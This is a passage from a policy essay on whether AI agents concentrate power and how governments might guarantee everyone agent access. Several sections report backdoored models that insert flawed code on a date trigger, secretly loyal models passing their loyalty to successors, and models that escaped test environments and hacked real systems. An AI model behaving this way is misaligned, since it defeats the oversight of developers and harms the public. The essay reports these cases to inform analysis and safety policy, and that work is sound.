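times as capable as the second's. With a three-month head start and a four-month doubling time, that is 2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7. Three months is a realistic figure. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about that far behind the best public models in December, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Dario Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The doubling time is less certain. With Mozilla's estimate of 5.5 months for the length of tasks that closed agents can handle, the same head start is worth a factor of 1.5.

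An agent 1.7 times as capable as its rival would win 63% of the time under the simple formula for the contest over a flat. That advantage is useful but doesn't put anyone beyond challenge, so anyone arguing that it leads to lasting power has to explain why the gap would grow.

If a leader is 1.7 times as capable as a follower and both improve at the same rate, that ratio stays the same. It shrinks if the follower improves faster, which is plausible because followers can see what worked, read published research and hire the leader's staff. If the leader's capability doubles every four months and the follower's every three, the follower catches up after nine months. But if the follower's capability takes six months to double, the leader is 3.4 times as capable after a year.

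A head start can also become more valuable without getting any longer, because each month counts for more when progress speeds up.

| Head start | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

There is some evidence of such a speed-up. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that help cut the doubling time from eight months to four, a competitor that stayed three months behind on the same path would trail by a factor of 1.7 instead of 1.3. But the finding covers only Anthropic, and its competitors presumably use AI in their research too, so it does not show that Anthropic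 is pulling away from them.

### Agents that pay for more agents

Agents can also earn the money to run more agents. Suppose a company's agents bring in $1.10 each month for every dollar it spends on them, and the company spends all of that money on agents the next month. Its budget for agents doubles about every seven months and grows nearly tenfold in two years. A household whose agent recovers a $300 deposit will probably spend the money on something other than agents.

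A company stops growing when it runs out of profitable work for its agents. A landlord with 5,000 flats has a limited number of deposits to contest, and if there is enough work for three times as many agents, the landlord reaches the limit within a year. General-purpose agents may raise this limit, since the agents that contest deposits could also run a removals business. Growth therefore seems most likely to compound in companies that can keep finding new uses for agents.

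A data advantage can also compound. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which a dominant firm uses its data to improve its agents, the better agents attract more users, and those users generate more data. An insurer that has handled a million appeals knows which arguments succeed, and a new competitor cannot buy that knowledge. But Sharp and colleagues also describe how cheap, capable agents let a startup run operations that used to require a large staff. The loop probably matters more in insurance, where records of past cases are valuable, than in a business such as web design.

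### Whether competition will erode the lead

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". The events of 2026 mostly support this claim. An open-weight model matched Mythos 5 in simulated attacks within about five months, and Dots reached the $20 plan in less than three months.

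Developers were selling most of their strong models within weeks or months of finishing them, which gave competitors something to imitate. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would give them much less to imitate. Competitors also need computing capacity to catch up, and they may not be able to buy enough.

Competition between developers also helps their customers more than it helps everyone else. Three equally strong companies may keep prices low and stop one another from dominating the industry, but the rest of the economy would still depend on all three. And each company has a reason to use a new model for its own research as early as possible, since a competitor may already be doing so.

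### When owners and rulers need fewer people

Most people could lose power even if nobody set out to take it from them. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those institutions' hold on power, for example by voting. AI that does people's work would remove the first reason. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff, then lay off existing ones, and then replace their managers. In their illustration, an AI system does one junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. A company that kept its staff out of loyalty would lose business to one that didn't.

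The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that depends on oil money gains little revenue from educating its citizens, so it has less reason to build schools. Drago and Laine predict that governments will come to depend on taxes from AI companies and companies that use AI. They suggest that one sign of this would be government budgets that begin to look like those of oil states. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD members, which are mostly rich countries.

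Oil states differ widely in how they treat their citizens, however. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services rapidly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality was still 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers' policies depend on what they believe threatens their rule. A population that contributes little to the budget can therefore still get schools and hospitals if its ruler thinks neglecting it would be dangerous.

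Norway had a stable democracy before it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of the money. Pensioners are another counterexample. They do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote. Losing their economic usefulness would weaken people, but it would not leave them powerless while elections still decided who governs. The worst outcome would require people to lose their political leverage as well. Drago and Laine foresee this danger too, because they think AI and robots will eventually replace people in armies and government offices.

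The evidence so far covers only the start of this process. Studies reviewed by Sharp and colleagues found relatively stable employment across whole economies, but in the industries most exposed to AI, companies hired fewer juniors and kept or added senior staff. That resembles the hiring freeze that Drago and Laine predict, but most of the data predate agents. Economic models differ in their predictions of what comes later. In one scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Drago and Laine cite, wages collapse as machines take over every task. In another, only people can do some tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Drago and Laine themselves list regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers among the factors that could slow the change.

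They propose spreading AI widely as part of the solution, first through tools that make people more productive and later through AI systems that serve individual users. An analyst who loses her job could use a good agent to start a small business. But if her former employer can run the same agents, it needs neither her nor her agent. Access gives her bargaining power only if she also has something others want, such as her clients' trust, local knowledge or a vote. A guaranteed minimum of agent use would therefore help with many problems, but it would not give people bargaining power by itself.

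### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how someone could deliberately use AI to concentrate power. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse or warn others. Suppose a plot needs 500 accomplices and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If agents can do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 82%. This calculation assumes that accomplices decide independently, but real ones watch one another, and coups with many participants have succeeded. Still, a plot that needs fewer people is easier to hide.

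Davidson and colleagues think AI agents could concentrate power in several ways. A head of government could openly replace civil servants and officers with agents that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve their own interests, and the government might then install it throughout its offices without knowing about this loyalty. If the model later helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. A small group with exclusive access to some agents could also gain an unmatched advantage in planning, weapons design or hacking. This last danger depends most directly on access rules, and it could come from company executives as well as politicians.

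Experimental evidence supports the possibility of hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A date trigger is far simpler than loyalty to a politician, so the experiment shows only that a model can behave well in ordinary training while keeping a harmful habit.

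Evidence that agents could carry out the rest of a coup is much weaker. Somebody has to arrest the opposition and guard the television station, and the plotters will need soldiers for that until robots can do it. Their opponents would also have agents, and could use them to look for suspicious orders or payments.

Agents could make coups harder. A frightened official may obey an illegal order, while an agent trained to refuse such orders might not, and Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train agents this way. The safeguard works only if the ruler cannot retrain the agent or replace it with a more obedient one. A citizen with a $20 subscription has no influence over that, so widening access to ordinary agents would do little to prevent a coup that relies on obedient agents.

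### What developers can do before release

At first, only the staff of the company that made a new model can use it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, warned that a developer could use an unreleased model to automate its research and get far ahead before anyone outside noticed. This could happen because most oversight focuses on models that companies release.

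Amodei has called AI companies themselves a danger. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he pointed out that they control large data centres, train the strongest models, know best how to use them and can influence "tens or hundreds of millions of users". Chief executives rarely describe their own companies' power this way, and he had little commercial reason to exaggerate it.

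Governments can also have exclusive use of agents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. A country may have good reasons to do such work and to keep it secret, but citizens cannot judge how their government uses agents they do not know about. The US government also showed in June that it could order a developer to cut off other users.

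Developers also have safety reasons to limit their own staff's use of a new model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of internal test environments during the summer and in some cases hacked into real systems. Anthropic has since delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This delay narrows the gap between insiders and the public, which most safety restrictions widen.

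### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable. According to Lotz, Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The company is adopting the wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. Amodei proposes that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

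The head-start formula gives a rough estimate of the difference. If all progress stopped during the wait, a company whose capability doubles every four months would lose a factor of 1.08 in capability over 14 days, 1.4 over 60 days and 1.7 over 90 days. The actual loss is smaller because the company can continue its research with older models.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effect with a more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In this model, the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks, if the wait stays in force throughout. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are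 highly uncertain, and the longer ones assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

Anthropic also delayed starting its next model's main training run by at least six weeks. Because research continues in the meantime, Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is probably a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait matters more if it interrupts the use of new models in research, because it slows the feedback that could make a lead grow.

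But the wait does not give anyone outside Anthropic access to the model. As announced, it covers only research on capabilities, so staff could use the new model for other work, such as security or building products. It also does not apply to other developers. If a competitor used its own new model immediately, Anthropic might lose its lead to a company that takes fewer precautions, which is one reason Amodei wants a law that covers the whole industry.

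Safety delays can lengthen a developer's internal head start. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough. That is a sound reason to withhold a model from the public, but if staff could use it for most purposes during the pause, they would be further ahead of everyone else when the pause ended. Limits on internal use, like the one Anthropic placed on its earlier model, can prevent this.

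### Who owns the computers

AI agents need computing capacity to run. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's computing capacity for AI, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026). Goodman argues that controlling this capacity can be as powerful a tool of domination as controlling a model's weights.

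Contracts and competition limit these companies' control over the capacity they own. They rent much of it to AI developers under contracts that a court can enforce, and they compete for customers, so a developer in a dispute with one company can try another. But all four are American, so the US government could give orders to the owners of most of the world's capacity. Open weights offer limited protection against that, because a hospital that downloads a model still needs computing capacity to run it.

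Customers further down have less protection. Suppose a small firm earns $100,000 a month from work that agents do, and its provider makes $5,000 a month from the firm. If the provider cuts it off and the firm switches to another agent that can do 70% of the work, the firm loses $30,000 a month and the provider loses $5,000. If there is no other agent, the firm loses all $100,000. A thousand such firms leaving together would cost the provider $5 million a month, so customers have some power as a group if they have another agent to switch to.

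Sharp and colleagues expect that the people who depend most on an agent will often be those with the fewest alternatives, because people with money can pay a lawyer or an accountant when the service fails. An outage that would be a nuisance for the insurer could cause Sally to miss the deadline for her appeal.

Customers' power also depends on the provider wanting to sell. A company will sell a spare hour of computing time for $10 if it has no better use for it. If its own agents could earn $15 in that hour by trading shares or designing drugs, it would make more money by keeping the hour. Drago and Laine expect AI companies both to sell agents to every other business and to take over as much of those businesses' work as they can. If taking over the work became much more profitable than selling agents, customers would be in the same position as the citizens of an oil state, whose government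 does not need their taxes.

This has not happened yet, because selling access is still a large business for the leading developers. Zuckerberg promises that Meta will devote "the significant majority" of its computing to people's own goals. But Goodman points out that the companies would decide how to divide their computing. A user without a contract guaranteeing her a share can do little if Meta changes its mind.

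### Wide access as a balance of power

Zuckerberg argues for wide access partly on safety grounds. He calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argues that relying on the goodwill of an absolute power has historically turned out badly. If many people and organisations have strong agents, customers will be able to detect when a company cheats them, and journalists will be able to search every public record when an official abuses his position.

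Amodei gives more weight to what some of those users might do. He writes that when many developers build powerful AI, the way they build it "matters enormously". Even if a thousand developers are careful, one that ignores safeguards can still cause harm. He does not want a monopoly either, and he favours laws that would let the government block dangerous models.

According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman has warned against losing control of powerful AI and against leaving it to a few organisations. He and Brockman therefore favour both competition and limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

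Whether exclusive control or wide access is more dangerous depends on how well people can defend themselves. Suppose one group has exclusive control of a dangerous ability, with a 5% chance of abusing it in a given year. If 1,000 groups have the ability instead, and each has a 0.01% chance of attempting a mass attack, the chance of at least one attempt is 9.5%, and exclusive control looks safer. But if defences stop nine attacks in ten, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 1%, and wide access looks safer. Nobody knows the true probabilities. The harms also differ, since a dictatorship might last for decades, while an engineered virus could kill millions before anyone could respond.

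The balance-of-power argument is strong for agents that negotiate, check accounts or research the law, and weak for help with biological weapons. A tenant is better protected when her agent argues as well as her landlord's, but teaching a second person to make a dangerous virus protects nobody from the first person who learned. Help with finding software flaws falls in between, since defenders can repair the flaws if they get that help in time.

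Wide access to agents does not guarantee a balance of power, even for harmless abilities, because a company can still run far more agents than a citizen can. People can make up some of the difference by organising. For example, a tenants' union could pool its members' agents and evidence against a landlord who owns 5,000 flats.

Drago and Laine suggest reducing the conflict by strengthening defences first. If hospitals could stop most cyberattacks and health agencies could quickly detect and contain a new virus, governments would have a weaker case for keeping strong models in a few hands. Building these defences would take years and a lot of money, and Lifland doubts there will be enough time unless an international agreement slows AI development. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first.

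Until the defences improve, developers can limit what they withhold to the most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. But these abilities, especially in hacking, are also among the most useful for a coup, so whoever keeps them has to be accountable to somebody. If only the developer and one government agency can use a model, nobody else can contradict their claims about what it can do or how they are using it. Giving access to several independent organisations, including some in other countries, would at least allow those claims to be tested.

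## Ways to guarantee everyone a minimum of agent use

Citizens can organise their agents against a large landlord only if they have agents. A guaranteed minimum is an amount and quality of agent use that everyone is sure to get, whatever they can pay. It would do little to help someone compete with a richer rival for a flat, but it would let Sally contest her insurer's refusal. There are five main ways to provide one.

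| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the provider | What people get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free commercial plan | The company, from ads, subscribers or investors | The user | Mostly a chatbot | The company can cut it at any time |
| Voucher | Taxpayers, or AI companies through a levy | The user | Credit to spend with any certified provider | Many people may never claim or use it |
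| Bulk purchase | Taxpayers, at a discount | The government | A subscription to one or a few services | Leaving the supplier becomes expensive |
| Public agent | Taxpayers | The government | An agent linked to public services | The state controls an agent that people may need against it |
| Share of computing | Whoever gives up the capacity | Whoever issues the shares | Computing to use, sell or donate | Computing alone does not file an appeal |

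Companies already offer free plans, which cost taxpayers nothing, but these plans mostly offer conversation. Even if companies added agents, the plans wouldn't guarantee a minimum of use, because a company could lower its limits whenever computing capacity ran short.

### The Token Floor

In August 2026, Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, published the most detailed American voucher proposal, the Token Floor, in Tech Policy Press. Congress would set up an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would negotiate bulk prices with certified AI providers. Every American would get a monthly allocation of tokens. In Frazier's example, a taqueria owner named Maria could use hers for legal help, business planning or translation.

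Frazier's central rule is portability. People could spend their tokens with any certified provider, choosing a model the way they choose a bank. This is meant to stop the scheme from becoming a subsidy for one company. It would also let people leave a provider whose agent served them badly, if they noticed the bad service.

Switching agents would still be hard with portable tokens. After a year, Maria's agent would have stored details about her suppliers, her lease and how she likes her letters written, and it would have permission to use her accounts. If she had to set all that up again with a new provider, she might stay with one she disliked. Certification could require providers to export an agent's memory and settings in a form that competitors can read.

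Certification rules also determine who can compete. If they required paperwork that only a large company could easily produce, the big developers would get most of the money, and a small host offering an open-weight model at a quarter of the price might get none. Since tokens are no use without a harness, the credit should also pay for finished services, such as an appeals tool that charges by the case.

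Sally may want nothing from an agent for ten months and then need a lot of help in one week. Credit that expires every month would suit her less well than it would suit someone who regularly plans meals with an agent. Letting people save credit for a year would fix this, but the government could then count on less of it going unused.

Frazier suggests two ways to pay for the fund. One is a charge on the revenue of frontier model providers above some threshold. The other is to redirect money from the Universal Service Fund, the federal scheme that subsidises telephone and internet service.

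### What $20 a month for everyone would cost

Suppose the grant were $20 a month, the price of the cheapest plans that include an agent, and went to all of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States. It would cost

$20 × 12 × 260 million = $62.4 billion a year,

before any discounts or unused credit. The Universal Service Fund authorised $8.45 billion of support in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Hits Record 38.8% in Third Quarter* (2026). The grant would therefore cost about 7.4 times as much as the whole fund, and about 68 times as much as Lifeline, the part that lowers poor households' phone and internet bills.

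Redirecting the entire fund would provide $2.71 a month for each adult. That is slightly less than the $2.76 cost of one attempt at a long task with a hosted open-weight model, if most of the text is repeated. But the money now pays for rural networks and connections in schools, libraries and clinics, and people without a connection can't use most agents.

The fund also could not simply grow, because it raises its money through a levy on telephone companies' revenue from interstate and international calls, and that revenue is shrinking. *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the levy is about to reach its third record in a row. The FCC put the revenue subject to the levy at $7.2 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $29 billion a year, so even a 100% levy would raise less than half of the grant's cost.

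The fund is also in legal trouble. In October, a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had no authority to create the company that runs it, because Congress had never specifically approved one. *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* (Lide and Stokes, 2026) explains that the ruling cancels only one quarter's levy, but that the same reasoning could apply to later ones. Phone companies still have to pay in the meantime. Frazier's plan avoids this flaw if Congress creates the new fund and says who may run it.

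A charge on AI companies would draw on a growing source of revenue. At a rate of 5%, qualifying revenue would have to reach $1.25 trillion to pay for the full grant. The companies would probably pass much of the charge on to customers, as most phone companies do, and customers could avoid it by moving to providers that are below the threshold or abroad. However, the companies would get most of the money back when people spent their grants.

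Discounts and unused credit could greatly lower the bill. The federal government has already negotiated half-price usage for public employees, so the table includes that discount as a possibility.

| Share of the credit that people use | Full price | Half price |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $62.4 billion | $31.2 billion |
| 50% | $31.2 billion | $15.6 billion |
| 20% | $12.5 billion | $6.2 billion |

The lowest cost in the table is less than the current fund, but only because it assumes that four-fifths of the credit goes unused, and a scheme with so little use would have mostly failed. Some of the credit that is used would also go to people who already pay for an agent. If 30 million adults had a $20-a-month plan, $7.2 billion of the grant each year would replace their own spending.

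Limiting the grant to the poorest 50 million adults would cut the full cost to $12 billion. But they might have to prove their income on the kind of form they need an agent to complete. The government could avoid this by enrolling everyone who already receives food assistance or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

### Counting finished tasks instead of tokens

The amount of work covered by a minimum set in tokens would change every few months. Suppose everyone gets 5 million tokens a month, and an agent uses 2.2 million to attempt an insurance appeal. The allowance covers two attempts. If a new agent does the same work with 500,000 tokens, the allowance covers ten. If the new agent instead reasons at greater length and uses 6 million, the allowance doesn't cover a single attempt.

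The government's cost would be just as unstable. Five million output tokens cost $250 from GPT-6 Astra and $50 from GPT-6 Sol. A supplier paid by the token would have a reason to provide the cheapest tokens it could, even if its agent failed more often.

A fixed sum of money is better, since people can shop around, but it doesn't show whether they can get anything done. The useful figure is the cost of a finished task. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, and the user can try again until it works, a finished task costs c/p on average. At $2.76 an attempt and a 50% success rate, that is $5.52. Three such tasks a year for every adult would cost

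260 million × 3 × $5.52 = $4.3 billion.

That is about half the size of the Universal Service Fund. The success rate is invented, and the total excludes the cost of the harness and of distinguishing good appeals from bad ones. Adding 20 minutes of a human adviser's time to each task, at $10 per task, would raise the total to $12.1 billion. Human help would cost nearly twice as much as the computing, but the scheme would still cost a fifth as much as the $20 grant.

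A government could publish a list of tasks that anyone should be able to complete with the guaranteed minimum agent, such as renewing a benefit, contesting a refused insurance claim and checking a lease against local law. Each year, independent testers would give the agent to ordinary people and count how many completed the tasks before the deadline. The sample should include people who use screen readers or speak minority languages. Providers would be tempted to train their agents for the listed tasks, so the testers would need to keep some tasks secret.

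American telephone law already contains a similar idea. The statute quoted in the Fifth Circuit's *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026) defines universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" that the FCC must set periodically. In practice the FCC moved slowly, raising its benchmark for broadband speed in 2015 and not again until 2024. An agent that was good enough nine years ago would be useless now. Nicole Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution wants policymakers to judge guaranteed access by its applications, "not just infrastructure", according to Next TV's *Rethinking Universal Service, Putting Responsibility on Platform Firms*.

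### What earlier subsidies got wrong

Many people never claim the help they are entitled to. The US Lifeline programme takes $9.25 a month off a phone or internet bill, yet only about a fifth to a quarter of eligible households have used it in recent years. The Affordable Connectivity Program, which began during the pandemic, offered up to $30 a month and enrolled about 23 million households, still fewer than half of those eligible. It ended in 2024 when its money ran out, and people who had just come to rely on it lost the discount. Suddenly ending an agent subsidy could do more damage, because an agent might be halfway through handling somebody's appeal.

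Many people who qualify for free AI subscriptions may also not claim them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Plus for veterans and servicemembers* (2026), more than 20,000 veterans and people leaving the US armed forces claimed a free year of ChatGPT Plus in the past year. Roughly 200,000 people leave the forces each year, so if most of them qualified, perhaps one in ten signed up. Some of the others may already have had a subscription or not wanted one.

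Suppliers can also profit from a subsidy that achieves little. Dine's *We Have the Tools to Head Off the Newest Digital Divide* cites Starlink, which has sought a guaranteed payment for making satellite internet available, whether or not people get online. If the government paid an AI company $20 a month for every adult with an account, and half of them never used it, the company would collect $31.2 billion a year for unused accounts. Paying for use would prevent this, and paying for finished tasks would be better still where someone independent can confirm they are finished.

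Paying providers for each customer can tempt them to enroll people who don't qualify. Phone companies used to check the eligibility of their own Lifeline customers, and they were paid for each one they accepted. In 2017, the US Government Accountability Office could not confirm the eligibility of 36% of the 3.5 million subscribers it examined. A separate body now does much of the checking. An agent scheme that covered every adult would not need to check incomes, but it would still have to detect duplicate and invented users.

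Most of the Universal Service Fund doesn't go to poor customers. In 2025, it spent $4.55 billion on networks in places that are expensive to serve and $924 million on Lifeline discounts. Some of the network spending is justified, because a discount doesn't help people where no company has laid a cable. The nearest equivalent for agents is a language or disability that developers neglect. Vouchers might never create enough demand for developers to serve a language with a few thousand speakers, so a government would have to pay for the development directly.

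Rural electrification offers a more hopeful precedent. The federal loans that brought power to American farms went largely to cooperatives that the farmers owned. A cooperative could also run an open-weight agent. If renting a large server costs $29,200 a month and 10,000 members each use it for one task, the computing comes to $2.92 a member. That is slightly more than a commercial host charges, and it doesn't include paying anyone to maintain the server. For the extra money, the members would control which model they use and who can read their files.

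### Buying subscriptions in bulk

Governments have so far bought AI mainly for their own staff. In September, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced a deal with the US General Services Administration that drops a licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage. The deal covers federal agencies, and OpenAI extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments. California joined with a statewide agreement on 4 December. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants* suggests that residents could get faster decisions on their applications.

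Faster decisions would help people who are waiting for a benefit. But these deals give the agent only to the office, so if a claimant disagrees with the office, only the office has been given help.

A large buyer can still negotiate a much lower price per person. In 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Sam Altman and Britain's technology secretary had discussed providing ChatGPT Plus to the whole country, at a cost of up to £2 billion. The government did not pursue the idea. The price would have been up to £29 for each of about 69 million people, presumably for a year, when individual subscribers paid about £20 a month. OpenAI could have offered such a low price partly because it expected many people to use the service little or not at all.

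Estonia chose a smaller group, about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades. Its AI Leap programme, which the government and private companies fund together, began offering their schools AI tools and teacher training in September 2025. A country of 1.4 million people can organise this quickly, and teachers can help pupils who would otherwise ignore a free account. But the number of pupils with access does not show whether they learn more, and help with schoolwork is different from the help an agent gives when it acts for an adult in a dispute.

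Sharp and colleagues warn that guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock a government in and weaken competition. For example, if a government buys agents for 10 million people, moving them to another provider might cost $60 each in retraining and reconnecting accounts. Over a two-year contract, that is $2.50 per person per month. The existing provider could charge up to that much more than its rivals, or $300 million a year in total, before switching would save the government money. A provider may therefore profit in the long run from offering a very low introductory price.

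A contract that required suppliers to export users' data would reduce this danger. So would buying from several companies and letting people choose among them. The bulk purchase would then look much like Frazier's voucher, with the Treasury negotiating prices and users picking the provider.

### South Korea's agent for every citizen

South Korea will test the idea nationally when its "AI for All" service launches on 15 December, so there are no results yet. The Korea Economic Institute of America judges that no other country has attempted anything close (Kim, 2026, *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*). Korean officials defend the plan by comparing AI access to arithmetic and the Korean alphabet, basic skills that everyone needs (Han, 2026, *Can AI be a public utility?*).

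The science ministry chose three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, to run the service, as Nam (2026) reports in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*. The groups share 512 Nvidia B200 processors this year, and the state will pay part of the running costs from 2027. Everyone can use the service for free, without usage limits.

South Korea's free AI programme will include agents as well as chatbots. Stan's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026) describes a tender that called for an agent to find benefits people qualify for and file the applications. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026) reports that the agents will connect to government systems. People will also be able to make reservations and payments by messenger, phone call or text message, according to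 *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026). Phone calls are a sensible addition because they could reach older people who wouldn't install an app.

"Unlimited" use may be hard to deliver. In *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026), the Korea Times estimated that 256 processors could serve 18.4 million people a day if each person asked four short questions. The estimate assumed a medium-sized model producing 10,000 tokens a second on each processor, and peak demand at six times the average. Under the same assumptions, the 512 processors could serve about 37 million people a day.

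The same assumptions imply much less access to agents. If one long task takes 200,000 tokens of output, the 512 processors could complete about 369,000 attempts a day, or one for each of the country's 52 million residents every 141 days. Spreading the work evenly over day and night would shorten the wait to 24 days. It could be shorter still, because the companies have to add computing of their own and most people won't want an agent every month. But agents read far more than they write, and SK Telecom's main model has nearly ten times as many parameters as the one in the estimate, so capacity per processor could be much lower. The operators will probably have to ration agents, perhaps with queues or weaker models.

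The programme is also industrial policy. Under the original terms, at least half of the models had to be domestic and independently trained, and at least 30% of use had to go to domestic models from other companies. This protects the country if a foreign developer or government withdraws access, as the US government did with Fable 5 in June. But an operator could also send someone's benefit application to a weaker model to meet its quota. Naver, which runs the country's largest mobile platform, stayed out, reportedly because the schedule and the duty to use other companies' models made the returns too small.

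### An agent that can act against the state

People need an agent's help most when a public office has refused them something. Suppose a man asks the state's agent to appeal against the loss of his disability allowance. The ministry that pays for the agent would save money if the appeal failed. An instruction to "avoid unnecessary appeals" might be enough to bring that about without anyone ordering the agent to lose, and the man would see only a polite explanation of why his case looked weak.

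Legal aid has a similar conflict, since the state pays both the prosecutor and the public defender. Countries manage it by making the defence lawyer answerable to the client and independent of the prosecutor. A public agent would need the same separation, with published instructions and a board that ministers could not easily dismiss. Testers could also give the public agent and several private ones 1,000 matching cases. If the private agents won many more appeals than the public one against the government, but no more against insurers, the gap should be investigated as possible bias toward the government.

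A governing party could also exert political control more subtly, by having the agent announce new benefits shortly before an election or describe a disputed reform in the government's own terms. South Korea has three competing operators, so users can switch. But one ministry selected all three, and it withheld the applicants' scores at their request.

Privacy is a harder problem for an agent than for a benefits website. To file one application, the agent may read someone's bank statements, medical letters and messages to a landlord. A government that kept this could search it later for tax fraud or the names of protesters. Telecompaper's *Korea outlines plans for 'AI for Everyone' services* lists privacy and security measures among the ministry's preparations, but the important safeguards would be legal. The office that decides a claim should receive only the finished form, and the police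 should need a court order for anything else.

Private operators have conflicts of interest too. KT plans to offer its service through the property platform Zigbang, one of its partners. A tenant who asks the agent to find a flat should be able to find out whether it favours Zigbang's listings.

These risks favour a public agent with a narrow job, at least at first. Finding benefits and filling in forms requires access to government systems, which a public body can arrange more easily than a private company. Disputes with the government should go to an agent that the state pays for but does not run.

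### Public models and public computing

A government can also provide an open model and leave others to build agents with it. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model in two sizes, along with its training data and methods. A Swiss hospital or canton can run it without depending on a foreign company. But the larger version has only 70 billion parameters, and it performed well below the best commercial models when it was released. A resident who wants help with an appeal would also still need software that lets the model act as an agent and someone to host it.

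Public computing for researchers has a similar limit. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and it has since given hundreds of research projects computing time and other tools, many of them donated by companies. Researchers submit proposals, and reviewers choose among them. That works for a university laboratory that cannot afford its own processors, but it would suit Sally poorly, because she needs help writing a letter and would have to write a proposal first.

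Both programmes could still indirectly lower the cost of a guaranteed minimum. A public laboratory could train a small open-weight agent to handle benefit forms in every national language and let libraries, charities and companies use it. Vouchers could then pay for the hosting.

### Universal basic compute

In May 2024, Sam Altman suggested giving everyone a share of the computing behind GPT-7, a future model, as a possible alternative to cash. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024) reports that he called this "universal basic compute". People could use their share, resell it or, in the example TechSpot quotes, donate it to cancer research. Altman had previously backed an experiment that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month.

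A share of a company's computing capacity keeps up with the technology, which is a clear advantage over a fixed number of tokens. If the company doubles its capacity and its agents need half as much computing for each task, every share covers four times as many tasks. A share that people can sell might also give them some bargaining power, because companies would want to buy it.

Letting people sell their share of computing is also a weakness. A tenant who is short of rent in March would probably sell hers, and then have no agent when the landlord tried to evict her in April. Large companies would be the likely buyers, so they could end up with much of the computing, as they do now, although the sellers would at least have the money. One compromise would be to reserve enough of each share for a few tasks and let people sell only the rest.

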